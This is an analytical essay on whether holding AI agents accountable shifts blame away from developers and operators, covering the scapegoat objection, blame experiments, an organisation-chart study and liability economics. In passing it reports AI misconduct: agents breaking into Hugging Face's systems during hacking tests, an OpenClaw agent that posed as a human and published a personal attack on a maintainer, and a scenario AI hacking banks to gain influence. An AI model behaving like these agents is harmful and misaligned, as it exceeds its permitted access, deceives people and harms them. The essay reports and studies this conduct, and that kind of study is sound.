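The driver in Tempe fits Elish's description less well than the Air France pilots do, because they faced a confusing emergency and she only needed to watch the road. If she was watching a show, she deserved blame. But Uber had given one person a job that people do badly, and had disabled a safeguard that would have compensated for her inattention. If people treated her fault as a reason to overlook Uber's, they shifted blame from the company to her.

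### Would an accountable AI have protected anyone?

If people had regarded Uber's driving system as an agent and held it accountable for Herzberg's death, the safety driver might have faced less public anger, because she would no longer have been the only culprit. But her guilt depended on her own failure to watch the road, which the car's failure does not excuse, so she would probably have benefited more in press coverage than in court.

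The effect on Uber is harder to predict. When the police chief said that "the Uber" was probably not at fault, he seemed to clear both the car and the company. If he had blamed the car, people would have asked why it did not brake, which would have drawn attention to the company's decision to disable the Volvo's safety feature. Blaming the AI would have protected Uber only if people had accepted the car's mistake as the whole explanation.

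On Flight 447, there was little to hold an AI accountable for. When the autopilot lost its airspeed reading, it disconnected, as its designers had intended. Blaming the autopilot would have been a mistake and would have drawn attention away from the frozen tubes, the misleading alarms and the pilots' training.

In the invoice case, an accountable agent could protect both the clerk and the company. The clerk could say she trusted the agent's judgment, which would be a reasonable defence given her workload. The managers could say the same with much less justification, since they decided how far to trust the agent. An investigator who considers each person's choices separately can accept the clerk's defence and reject the managers', but one who asks only whether the agent or a human was to blame will probably misjudge one of the two.

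### "Rogue" agents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during tests of the agents' hacking abilities. TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent "rogue" is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026) reports that in many such incidents the companies responsible have called their models "rogue", which shifts the blame onto the models. Bernard Montel, an executive at the security company Tenable, told the site that the word gives companies "a convenient scapegoat". He thinks it makes an engineering failure look like an unpredictable rebellion, so companies debate the morals of machines instead of restricting what agents can reach, and regulators become less likely to hold anyone liable.

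Montel also says that AI models have no agency and nearly always do what developers optimised them to do, though in a way that nobody anticipated. This is a weak basis for his objection, because List would dispute the claim about agency, and a company could still excuse itself by saying that nobody anticipated how its model would behave, without calling the model rogue. The objection is stronger if it rests on what the companies could foresee. TechRadar notes that in almost every case the companies were testing how far their agents would go. A company that tests an agent for dangerous behaviour knows that such behaviour is possible, so it has reason to contain the agent.

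People can call an AI agent "rogue" without excusing anyone. When a bank calls an employee a rogue trader, it accuses him of breaking its rules, and people still ask why his managers failed to notice. The word is misleading only if people who hear it stop asking why the AI company failed to notice what its agent was doing.

Calling an agent rogue is also not the same as claiming that its autonomy excuses the company, and there is little evidence that any company has made that claim about the 2026 incidents. TechRadar does not quote a company using the word "rogue", let alone offering that excuse. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" in its August report, according to The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?*. That phrase draws attention to what future systems might do, and perhaps away from what OpenAI should have done in July, but it does not blame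 the agents or excuse the company.

Some companies have defended their AI by saying that people were responsible. In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) cite a press report that an AI coding tool had caused outages at Amazon's cloud business. Amazon attributed the outages to user error. They also discuss a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth, in which the families of patients who died allege that it used an algorithm with a 90% error rate to deny care that doctors had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. That is a fair account of who decided if the reviewers were free to disagree with the algorithm, but if they had little time or authority to do so, they are in the same position as the invoice clerk.

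A company that sells or relies on an AI system has a reason to defend it, because customers may abandon a system they think caused a disaster. Elish's account predicts this, since a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation. Companies may therefore be more tempted to blame an operator than their own product, at least when there is an operator.

### Agents that apologise

Sometimes the agent is the only party anyone can see. OpenClaw is free software for running an AI agent on your own computer. In early 2026, an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and the project rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library. It later posted an apology and immediately went on submitting code to other projects.

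Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) examine the case in detail in *No One to Blame*. The agent had a blog and accounts on X and the code-sharing site GitHub, and it presented itself as a human programmer. OpenClaw's standard template, which includes the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone", encourages this. For over a week, nobody could identify the person running the agent. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw supported the agent, mostly in discussions that linked to its blog instead of to his own account of what happened.

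People who blamed the agent did not know who its operator was, so they were not ignoring a known culprit. But the agent's apology may have made it seem that someone had answered for the attack. When a person apologises, the victim has some reason to expect better behaviour, since the person remembers the promise and has a reputation to protect. The agent's apology gave Shambaugh little such assurance, and the person who could have changed its instructions or switched it off had promised nothing.

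A company's chatbot raises a similar problem even though everyone knows who runs it. In January 2026, press reports said Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had "apologised" for producing sexualised images of children. Critics objected that this wording spared xAI from blame. A chatbot will usually write an apology when a user asks for one, so the apology is not evidence that the company admits a fault or plans to correct it. But readers who see a headline saying Grok is sorry may think the responsible party has responded.

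This objection would hold even if Grok were blameworthy. If an employee insults a customer and apologises, the customer may still want to hear from the employer who failed to train him. An AI system's apology could add to the company's but could not replace it.

### How practitioners describe deflection

Nguyen and colleagues also analysed interviews with 27 AI professionals, 13 with a technical background, 7 with a legal one and 7 who worked on the social side of technology. They combined these with 15 academic papers to list 20 conditions under which nobody is accountable for what an AI system does. One is blame deflection, in which people use disclaimers or design choices to pass blame to another company, users or the AI system.

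A machine-learning engineer said an AI developer could think, "I am just using someone else's component", like Boeing blaming a supplier for a failure. Another engineer said that in ordinary software one can find the line of code that caused a problem, but an AI system works with probabilities, which makes it hard to accuse anyone. A researcher asked whether a developer is still accountable for a system that has spent six months learning from new data. That question is close to Matthias's argument about learning machines, and it could be an honest doubt or a convenient excuse.

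Several interviewees rejected blaming the machine. A computer science professor compared an AI system to a dog and said the victim of a bite sues the owner. An expert on regulation thought talk of conscious, autonomous systems was harmful because it distracts people from real harm. One researcher spoke of "accountability washing", apparently meaning that organisations use AI to avoid answering for their decisions.

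The interviews show that practitioners recognise blame deflection, but not how often it happens or whether it works. The researchers conducted them for a broader project, so they did not ask about deflection systematically. They coded 13 passages as blame deflection and 47 as describing how responsibility spreads within or between organisations, but they warn that such counts do not measure how common a problem is. The figures are compatible with the idea that companies blame one another more readily than they blame their machines.

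Nguyen and colleagues conclude that under some conditions nobody can be accountable "regardless of effort", because AI systems lack the capacities that accountability requires and no suitable human is available. They found 17 of their 20 conditions in the OpenClaw case, but people could change most of these. If every agent had been required to carry its operator's name, for instance, Shambaugh would have known whom to contact. Nguyen and colleagues largely accept this, since they say that effort fails only while the existing arrangements stay in place. Their strongest claim is that no arrangement could make an AI system itself accountable, but here they assume an answer to a question that List and his critics dispute.

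### Using blame to find the fault

Killoran and Park agree that AI systems cannot be responsible and that treating them as if they were "absolves designers and institutions". But they think it is a mistake to dismiss people who blame AI. Such complaints can help investigators find out what went wrong, and Killoran and Park distinguish three kinds:

- **Ignorance:** people say that they don't understand how the system reached its decision, which suggests that its makers or users have explained too little.
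- **Diminished control:** people say that the system overruled them or left them no choice, which suggests that an organisation has given it too much authority.
- **Condemnation:** people say that the system did something unacceptable, which suggests that its design or use breaks a shared moral standard.

If the invoice clerk complained that the agent worked too fast for her to stop it, her complaint would be about the agent, but an investigator could use it to find out who set her workload. The supplier might complain that the agent should never have changed his account number without asking him. That would lead the investigator to the managers who let it do so. In both cases, blaming the agent would help identify the people at fault.

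Killoran and Park's article is an opinion piece and does not test whether organisations that study such complaints find more faults. The categories can also mislead. A manager who says the system left him no choice may have given it that authority himself, so the same words can be useful evidence from the clerk and an excuse from him. Killoran and Park's proposal also depends on who reads the complaints. If only the managers who set the clerk's workload see her complaint, they can record it as a fault in the agent and ask the developer for a better model.

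## Whether blaming the AI reduces blame for people

A complaint about an AI agent may lead investigators to the people at fault, or it may satisfy everyone, so that nobody looks further. Killoran and Park expect the second, because they think treating AI systems as responsible absolves the designers. Whether they are right depends on how people divide blame when a human and a machine both contribute to a harm.

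### The scapegoat objection

As an argument against stance-based accountability, the worry has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Stance-based accountability directs blame at AI agents.
2. When people blame an AI agent for a harm, they blame the humans involved less.
3. Some of those humans deserve the blame they lose.
4. So stance-based accountability shields people who are to blame.

The first premise is close to true by definition. The third is true of the careless managers in the forged invoice case, but false of the clerk if 72 seconds per payment gave her no chance to do better. In that case, people who blame the agent and stop blaming her are correcting an injustice. An experiment in which participants blame a human less therefore doesn't show that the human has escaped responsibility, unless that human deserved the blame.

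The second premise is a claim about how people assign blame, and it does not follow from an AI agent's being blameworthy. How much blame the managers deserve depends on what they knew and decided, and learning that the agent had bad priorities of its own does not change either. People may still treat blame as a fixed total, so that blaming the agent more leaves less for the managers, or they may judge each party separately. The premise could be true even if no AI agent is ever blameworthy, since people can blame a machine by mistake and forget who owns it. Blaming the agent might even lead people to blame its owner more, as a badly behaved dog can make people think worse of its owner.

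### Three replies

Altehenger and Menges consider the objection in cases where a designer or company is blameworthy but the AI system is not. They call it a valid worry and offer three replies.

They first point out that they defend only a pro tanto reason to blame AI systems, so their view allows that people should sometimes blame only the designer or the company. This is true, but whoever is doing the blaming must then weigh the good of blaming the agent against the harm of overlooking a person, and few people know how great that harm is when they first hear what happened. The supplier who has just lost a payment cannot tell whether the managers were careless. The company can find out, but it gains if the supplier blames the agent. The reply therefore works better for careful people who already have the facts than for members of the public who have just read a headline.

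Their second reply is that sometimes no human is blameworthy, so blaming the AI lets no guilty person off. This applies to the agent that confused two suppliers with nearly identical names despite everyone's care. But establishing that everyone had taken care required investigating the developer's tests, the company's checks and the clerk's work. If people blame the agent first and then lose interest, that investigation may never happen. The reply supports blaming an agent once investigators have cleared the people around it, which may be too late to show the victim support quickly.

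Altehenger and Menges also argue that blaming the AI system can be right even when a person is to blame and some of the blame misfires. It may be important to respond at once, and the real culprit may not be there. They have in mind signals of solidarity, such as colleagues objecting when an agent posts a demeaning summary in a group chat. The drawback in that case is probably small, and the colleagues can reduce it further by asking who set the agent up. The argument is weaker when the harm is serious and the culprit is an organisation, because the victim may still be able to reach it. For example, if a company pays a forger whom nobody can find, the supplier he deceived can still telephone the company.

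These replies matter less if the second premise is false. If blaming an agent leaves people's view of its makers unchanged, there is little harm for other reasons to outweigh.

### Companies and their members

Philosophers faced a similar problem with companies, since blaming a company might seem to excuse its directors. Philip Pettit argued in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), and again with Christian List in the book *Group Agency* (2011), that a group and its members can both be responsible for the same harm.

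Part of their reason is that a group can reach a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose a company has three directors and will let its agent change account numbers only if the agent reliably spots forgeries and the bank can recover a misdirected payment. The directors vote on each condition separately.

| | Agent spots forgeries | Bank can recover payments | Policy is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
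| First director | Yes | No | No |
| Second director | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The company adopts the policy because each point wins by two votes to one, although two of the three directors think the policy unsafe. If money goes missing, those two can say that they voted honestly and lost on the point that mattered. The company may then deserve more blame than either of them, but blaming it doesn't settle whether they deserve some too. They may, for instance, if they knew that their votes could produce a policy most of them thought dangerous.

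The parallel with companies supports the point that one party's guilt need not reduce another's. It does not show that blaming an AI agent is as safe as blaming a company, because a company consists of people and acts only through them. A fine reduces the value of the owners' shares, and a public inquiry can question the directors. Blame directed at a company therefore tends to reach someone who can respond to it, although the company may pay its fine and keep the managers who caused the harm. An AI agent has no members, and criticizing it puts no pressure on its developer or deployer until somebody connects them with what it did.

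When Altehenger and Menges deny that it matters whether an entity consists of human beings, they are discussing whether people can sensibly revise their relationship with it. They are right about trust, since a customer can stop relying on a company or an AI system for much the same reasons. But whether the entity consists of human beings matters a great deal for the scapegoat objection. One way to keep the advantage of blaming companies is to treat the invoice agent as part of the company that uses it. The supplier would then say that the company paid the wrong account, and the agent's mistake would count as the company's own.

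### Adding a developer to the story

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports a series of online experiments on how people judge an AI system and the humans around it. Participants in Britain and the United States read about Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Participants then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They rated the parties separately, so they could give high scores to more than one.

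The 50 participants in the first study gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and Brown 45. A second study varied how much the AI decided for itself. Brown's rating was 87 and the AI's was 47 when he explicitly told it to hack the bank, but 50 and 74 when he asked only for money. In a third version, the AI chose the goal as well as the means, because it had concluded that money would increase its influence over society. The ratings hardly changed (49 for Brown and 73 for the AI). This suggests that once people think an AI agent chose to do wrong, a company gains little by describing it as even more independent.

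A further study brought in the developer. In the version where Brown only asked for money, the developer had not done enough security testing, and Brown had gone out for groceries while the AI worked. In the version where he ordered the hack, the developer's tests had revealed that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but it released the system anyway to beat its competitors. The average blame ratings were:

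| Version | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for money, no developer | 50 | 74 | – |
| Asks for money, developer tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| Orders the hack, no developer | 87 | 47 | – |
| Orders the hack, developer ignored its tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |

Carro and Lagnado conclude that the developer's presence reduced how responsible participants held the user, Brown, but did not affect their view of the AI. In the version without a criminal order, Brown's blame fell by 13 points, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and the AI's fell by a non-significant 5. But when Carro and Lagnado directly tested whether Brown's ratings fell more than the AI's, the difference was not significant for either cause or blame. They were also comparing two studies with different participants, whose average ages were about 38 and 46, and the stories differed in more than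 the developer. In the earlier one, for example, Brown wanted the money for a political campaign.

The figures are further evidence against the scapegoat objection. Participants blamed the developer more than the AI in both versions, although the AI had carried out the hack. Adding the developer also raised the total blame. In the version where Brown only asked for money, the average ratings added up to roughly 120 without the developer and 190 with it, so participants did not seem to be dividing a fixed amount of blame. When Brown ordered the hack, adding the developer did not reduce his blame.

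The developer also did not lose blame when participants blamed the AI more. The AI's blame rating rose from 49 in the version with a criminal order to 68 in the version without one, and the developer's rose slightly, from 78 to 82. The developer's conduct also differed between the two stories, so this is only suggestive. A better test of the second premise would keep the developer's conduct the same and change only how much blame the AI seemed to deserve.

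When Brown had only asked for money, participants blamed him less if Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. His rating was 28, compared with 50 when the story presented the AI as a single system. The language model received 70 and the tool 79. This fits the second premise, since people seem to blame the human less when there are two machines to blame. But Brown had asked for nothing illegal, so he may have deserved the lower rating, and the story included no developer whom participants could blame less. When he ordered the hack, describing the AI as two components did not lower his rating, which was 93.

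Another study swapped the roles, so that the AI asked Brown to generate money and he decided to hack the bank. Participants rated his blame at 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made the same decision. They rated the AI's blame for the innocent request at 26, compared with 50 for Brown when he had made it. People can therefore blame a machine heavily and still blame a human more for the same act. Carro and Lagnado think this is because people see humans as more autonomous.

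### Dividing blame or rating it

How researchers measure blame can make an AI look more like a scapegoat than it is. Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) describes three studies of how people judge AI systems involved in real wrongs, such as photo software that attached racist labels. The first looked for a correlation between how human-like a mind participants saw in the AI and how much they blamed it. In the other two, Joo tried to change how participants saw the AI, for example by giving it a name, age, height and hobby. Participants who saw a more human-like mind in the AI blamed it more.

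Participants who saw a mind in the AI gave the company a smaller share of the blame when they had to divide it among the parties. But Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds if they seem human* reports that the company's blame rating did not fall when participants rated each party independently. Joo nevertheless warns that companies could use AI systems as moral scapegoats.

A party's share of the blame can fall even when people blame it as much as before. Suppose someone rates a company's blame at 80 out of 100 and its AI's at 40. Asked to divide the blame between them, she would give the company two thirds. If she later learns something that leads her to raise the AI's rating to 80, the company's share falls to half, although its own rating is still 80. When a study asks people to divide 100 points of blame, any extra points for the AI must come from somebody else, even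 if people don't blame anybody else less.

In real life, however, people do have to divide their attention. A newspaper has one front-page headline, and an inquiry has limited hours. If the AI takes up half of that attention, the company may benefit even though nobody thinks better of it. So a measure that makes people divide blame is poor evidence that they have excused the company, but it may help predict where their attention will go.

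*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies that give the second premise its most direct support. In the first two, participants blamed agents who broke a norm more than agents who followed one, and it made no difference whether the agent was a human or a machine. In the third, participants who blamed one agent more blamed the other less, regardless of which one was the machine. If people generally reason this way, blaming an AI agent does reduce blame for humans, but blaming a clerk would also reduce blame for her managers. The critics' complaint would then apply to blaming any second party, not just an AI.

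Participants mainly judged by evidence of who had broken a norm, and the developer in Carro and Lagnado's study, which kept its high rating, had clearly broken one. The results therefore also suggest that an unpopular AI may draw less blame away from a company whose own carelessness is on record than from one whose part in the harm is unclear.

### AI on the organisation chart

Some companies already invite people to hold AI agents responsible by giving the agents job titles and places on the organisation chart. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary "AI employee" called Heath Ledger in a finance department. It matches invoices to orders, recommends whether to pay them and gets monthly performance reviews, but a human manager must approve each payment. Apart from its title and reviews, it is in much the same position as the agent that paid the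 forged invoice.

Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said that their organisation's leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said that AI agents appeared on their organisation or workflow charts. About a week later, 857 of them took part in an experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813.

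Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Those in human resources checked job descriptions, and those in finance checked budgets. The researchers told a third of the managers that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. They told another third that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to the manager. They told the rest that a human employee named Alex had written them. The documents were the same in all three groups.

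The main measure of checking was the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the passages a manager flagged that really were errors, and recall is the share of the errors that she found. The score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a manager flags ten passages and six are among the 15 errors in the drafts, her precision is 0.6, her recall is 0.4 and her score is 0.48. Managers who thought an AI tool had written the drafts also averaged 0.48.

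Across all 813 managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. Those reviewing ALEX-3's work scored only 0.004 lower than those reviewing the tool's. They assigned themselves 2 percentage points less of the accountability and the AI 3 points more.

The results were different for managers whose organisations already had AI agents on a chart. With the tool label, they scored 0.44 on average, and the AI-employee label lowered this by 0.07, or about 16%. It also raised the proportion who asked for another review from 50% to about 72%. When they divided 100 points of accountability for the documents, the AI-employee label lowered the share they gave themselves from 51 to about 42 and raised the AI's share from 19 to about 27. The human-employee label did not have these effects.

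A manager who signs off on a document shares responsibility for errors she could have caught, so the shift in points may be a small example of what the scapegoat objection predicts. But the points had to add up to 100, so the shift doesn't show that managers considered themselves less responsible in absolute terms. The drop in checking is better evidence, because nothing in the design forced managers who held the AI more accountable to find fewer errors. Even in this group, managers assigned more accountability to themselves than to the AI. Those who thought they had used a tool still gave it 19 points, so people can hold software accountable without it being called an "employee".

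The extra requests for review are harder to interpret. They may show that managers were passing on their work, or that they recognised how poorly they had done it. Wiles and colleagues rewarded managers who requested a review after finding fewer than half of the errors, and penalised those who requested one after finding most, so a manager who knew she had checked badly was right to ask. When a review cost nothing, almost all managers wanted one.

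The effect also rests on a fairly small group. If 23% of the 813 worked in organisations with AI on a chart, that is about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each label. A public registration from before the trial, Bedard's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), lists error detection and requests for review among the main outcomes. It does not mention this subgroup or the division of accountability, though the full analysis plan, which may include both, is not public. If researchers compare enough subgroups on enough outcomes, some will differ by chance. Wiles and colleagues did check whether how much managers used AI, their industry or the size of their company could explain the pattern, and found that none did.

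The experiment also does not show that adding an AI agent to a chart makes managers careless. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but the organisations had decided for themselves whether to put AI agents on their charts. Those that did tended to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI, and their managers may have differed in ways that no one measured. Managers also read that they had recently started using the tool, but that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months, so some may have trusted ALEX-3 because of its longer record. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because managers were not as lax with Alex, the human, who had also been there for six months.

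If the effect is real, it probably depends on whether managers find the idea of an AI employee credible, as Wiles and colleagues suggest. One manager they interviewed said nobody would give an AI a low performance review for a mistake, "but it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". The researchers call this an accountability wedge, in which people hold the AI responsible but only humans can face the consequences.

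### How the result reached the public

A July 2026 version replaces *Evidence on Oversight and Accountability* in the title with *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, this version also reports a 16% fall in error detection, again only among managers whose organisations list AI agents on a chart. The article says the label barely changed anything for most managers. The article's opening is less careful, claiming that managers review an AI's work less closely from the moment they start to think of it as a coworker.

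Other accounts left out the limit. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary by the consulting firm where several of the researchers work, cites a study of more than 1,200 managers. It says that when AI was an "employee", managers found 18% fewer errors, took 9 points less accountability and assigned 8 points more to the AI. These results applied to perhaps 190 of the 813 managers who completed the experiment properly, but a reader would assume they applied to all 1,200. A second BCG page, *How AI "Employees" Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026), repeats the 18%. Neither summary explains why this figure is higher than the 16% in the March draft, which measured the F1 score instead of counting errors.

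In *Harvard Business Review*, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues write that their randomised experiment found that humanising AI can erode professional identity and trust. The March draft supports a weaker claim. In its survey, managers whose leaders described AI as an employee worried more about their jobs and had less trust in how their organisations would use AI. That is a correlation, and when the researchers assigned the labels at random, the labels did not change managers' worries about job security. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass also opens with the broad claim but later says that the overall differences were insignificant and that the large effect was in the subgroup.

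The March draft gives the second premise some support in one kind of workplace and almost none elsewhere, but someone who read only the summaries would think the premise had passed a large experimental test. Kropp told Fortune (2026) that the research was not an argument against putting AI on organisation charts. He wants companies to define the agents' roles clearly so that employees still answer for their own mistakes, including mistakes in how they use AI.

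### Judging oneself and judging others

The managers in that experiment were partly judging themselves, which gave them a motive to be lenient. Dong and Bocian (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, found that people hold AI morally responsible when they commit a wrong themselves but not when someone else does.

So people may blame the same AI more when they helped cause the harm themselves. In the invoice case, the managers may sincerely believe that the agent was mostly at fault, while the supplier, who has no reason to protect them, sees the managers' part more clearly. Dong and Bocian's result supports the second premise for people with something to excuse, but gives less reason to think it holds for everyone else. The result is also a reason not to let a company decide alone how much of the blame belongs to its agent.

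People sometimes use an AI to excuse others as well. In *AI as a moral crumple zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) had pairs of people talk through either an ordinary messaging app or one that suggested replies written by AI, and arranged for some conversations to go well and others badly. When a conversation went badly, participants using the app with AI held the AI partly responsible, and they held the other person less responsible than participants using the ordinary app did. The title reverses Elish's term, because here the AI absorbs some of the blame that would otherwise fall on a person.

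This may have been a fair judgment. Someone who sends a suggested reply has not chosen every word, and the suggestion may have influenced what she said. The harm was also slight, and the person who escaped blame was another user, not the company that designed the suggestions. People may be much less generous to a bank after a theft than to a partner after an awkward chat.

### When people blame the human more

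Working with an AI can also increase the blame a person gets. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) concludes that pairing an employee with an AI may lead people to see the employee as the main person responsible, even when that is unwarranted. It suggests this happens because people see the human as the one free to choose. The paper warns that when loan or hiring decisions go wrong, staff may get more than their share of the blame.

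*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (2024) found that participants held a person more responsible for an AI's mistakes if the system had a manual mode that would let the person take over. They did so even when the person had no time to use it, as in a self-driving car crash. They were also more likely to see the person as a cause of the harm and to imagine how the person might have prevented it. Participants preferred systems with a manual mode, even when the AI was more efficient and the extra control cost more.

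The clerk's approval button is like a manual mode because it lets people imagine that she could have stopped the payment, although she had little time to discover that anything was wrong. These results suggest that people will tend to blame her too much unless they learn how her job works. If they do so because the AI seems to have no choices of its own, treating it as an agent might lower her blame rating to a fairer level. It might also lower the managers' rating, and none of these studies shows which would fall further.

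Blame also depends on how people understand the system and each person's role. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024) describes experiments with a mushroom-picking game in which an AI classified mushrooms incorrectly. In the first, participants blamed the AI less when it gave them more insight into how it worked. In the second, they blamed each party according to whether they thought it had a duty to prevent the mistake and could have done so. If people judge real cases this way, telling them who could have changed the agent's permissions should keep some blame on the managers, whatever they think of the agent.

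### Courts, regulators and companies

Most of these experiments gave participants the relevant facts and asked for a judgment. In the story about the bank hack, an investigation has already exposed the developer's poor testing. Outside a laboratory, the developer may be the only one who knows about its tests, and the public can't blame it for poor testing until somebody demands the records. The scapegoating that Nissenbaum feared happens at this earlier stage, when people have one explanation and stop asking for another. When the story already describes the developer's faults, a high blame rating is little evidence of how many people would have looked for them.

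Researchers could test this more directly by telling half of their participants that an inquiry had formally blamed an AI agent, and the other half only that the agent had caused the harm. Participants could then decide whether to spend some of their payment on investigating the company. The existing studies varied how independent an AI was, how human it seemed or what people called it, which are at best stand-ins for holding it accountable. People can call an agent an employee without thinking that it has beliefs and goals, or take the intentional stance towards a chess program without giving it a job.

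Unlike survey participants, courts hear each side's evidence and follow rules about what they must decide. A judge who considers each defendant's conduct in turn is doing something more like rating them separately than dividing 100 points among them, so Joo's independent ratings may be the better guide. Where a jury divides fault by percentage, an AI could reduce a company's share only if the court let the jury assign the AI a percentage. Carro and Lagnado think ordinary judgments about causes still matter in law, because courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm. But their participants read a short story and rated it alone, without hearing a lawyer argue that the developer was the real cause.

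Regulators differ even more from the people in these studies. They can demand documents and they deal with the same companies repeatedly, so they have the means and a reason to look past the first explanation. But public opinion may affect which cases they take up. If an angry public wants action against an AI agent and cares little about the firm that deployed it, an official with a limited budget may find the firm easier to ignore. We can't learn how often this happens from ratings of blame. We would have to compare what regulators did after similar incidents that the public described differently.

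The managers who reviewed documents for Wiles and colleagues most closely resemble the people who run AI agents, but the experiment took 20 minutes and nobody could lose a job over a missed error. People usually check more carefully when they expect to have to justify their work. A company that questions managers about each mistake might therefore see little effect from calling its AI an employee. The effect could be larger in a company like the one Krass describes, where a manager said that people responded to errors by asking why their AI agent, "Kevin", had made them.

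HCAMag reports that Wiles recommends giving every agent a human owner who answers for what it does, but the experiment did not test whether this would restore careful checking. In the invoice case, the owner should be the manager who decides what the agent may do and how many payments each clerk must approve. If the company named the clerk instead and still had her approve 400 payments a day, it would only make her easier to blame.

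## Effects on developers' incentives for safety

Blame and liability influence what companies do before any harm occurs. A company that expects to pay when its AI agent causes harm has a reason to spend money on preventing that harm. If the company expects the agent to take the blame and pay the damages, it has less reason to. So courts could be right to hold an agent accountable and still make future harm more likely, if they demanded less from the developer as a result.

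### When a precaution pays for itself

Economists who study accident law ask when a company would find a precaution worth its cost. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and cuts the probability of harm from *p*₀ to *p*₁. If the harm occurs, the developer loses *B*, which may be less than the victims lose. The developer's expected cost is *p*₀ × *B* without the precaution and *c* + *p*₁ × *B* with it. If it cares only about its expected costs, it pays for the precaution when

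*B*(*p*₀ − *p*₁) > *c*.

Suppose the developer of the invoice agent sells it to thousands of companies, and criminals could exploit its failure to detect forged letterheads, costing those companies' suppliers $100 million. More testing would cost the developer $4 million and cut the probability of this loss from 10% to 2%. If the developer has to pay for the whole loss, its expected cost is $10 million without the testing and $6 million with it ($4 million plus 2% of $100 million), so it does the testing.

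Now suppose that the agent alone is liable. It pays from a fund of $30 million, which the developer supplies and gets back if nothing goes wrong. The developer's expected cost is then $4.6 million with the testing and $3 million without it, so it skips the testing. The loss is now five times as likely as it would be with testing, and if it occurs, the suppliers recover less than a third of their money. Testing becomes worthwhile again if the developer also owes the remaining $70 million. In millions of dollars:

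| Who owes the 100 | Developer can lose (*B*) | Expected cost with testing | Expected cost without testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 100 | 6 | 10 |
| Agent alone, from a fund of 30 | 30 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Agent from the fund, developer for the other 70 | 100 | 6 | 10 |

In this example, testing pays only if *B* is more than $50 million, because $4 million divided by 0.08 is $50 million. Even a company worth billions would skip the testing if it could lose only the fund. If the testing cost only $1 million, however, it would pay whenever *B* was more than $12.5 million. Making the agent alone liable therefore discourages expensive precautions more than cheap ones.

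The incentive also depends on the developer getting the fund back. If it had to give the agent $30 million permanently, it would lose the money whether or not the agent caused harm. *B* would then be zero, and no precaution would be worth its cost to the developer, however large the fund was.

*B* includes everything the developer loses when harm occurs, such as customers who leave and staff who no longer want to work there, so moral blame matters as well as legal liability. Shifting moral blame to the agent is most dangerous where legal liability is weak. Suppose only the agent is liable, with its fund of $30 million, but the developer also expects a scandal to cost it $25 million in lost business. *B* is then $55 million, and the developer does the testing. If the public puts more of the blame on the agent, so that the scandal costs the developer only $15 million, *B* falls to $45 million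 and the developer skips the testing. But if the developer owes the full $100 million, the same change in public opinion doesn't affect its decision, because *B* is far above $50 million either way.

### The judgment-proof problem

Someone who cannot pay all the damages he owes is judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that this weakens the incentive to be careful. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because he can't lose more than he has. In Shavell's model, where injurers are liable for any harm they cause, people with very few assets take no care, and beyond that point care increases with assets.

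Judgment-proof companies may also do things that nobody should do. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant which could cause billions of dollars of damage. Similarly, suppose the invoice agent is worth only $5 million in total to everyone who makes or uses it. Even if the developer tests it, the testing and the remaining risk cost $6 million, so it would be better not to sell the agent. A developer that can lose only the fund expects to lose $3 million, so it may sell the agent anyway, without testing it.

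Shavell was writing about people and companies that really lack money. A large AI developer may have plenty, so a rule that made its agent alone liable would replace a solvent defendant with a judgment-proof one. Companies can already protect their assets in a similar way by putting a risky business into a subsidiary with few assets. One remedy Shavell discusses is to let victims claim from the parent company in such cases. Making the agent alone liable would give the developer the same protection without the need for a subsidiary.

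The problem is less severe if an injurer owes damages only when it has been negligent, because it can escape liability completely by taking care. In the example, a developer that did the testing would pay only the $4 million it costs, while one that skipped it would expect to lose 10% of *B*. The value of *B* above which testing saves the developer money would fall from $50 million to $40 million. A fund of $30 million would still be too small. The advantage would disappear if the court judged the agent's conduct instead of the developer's, because the agent might be negligent, and the fund would have to pay, no matter how well the developer had tested it.

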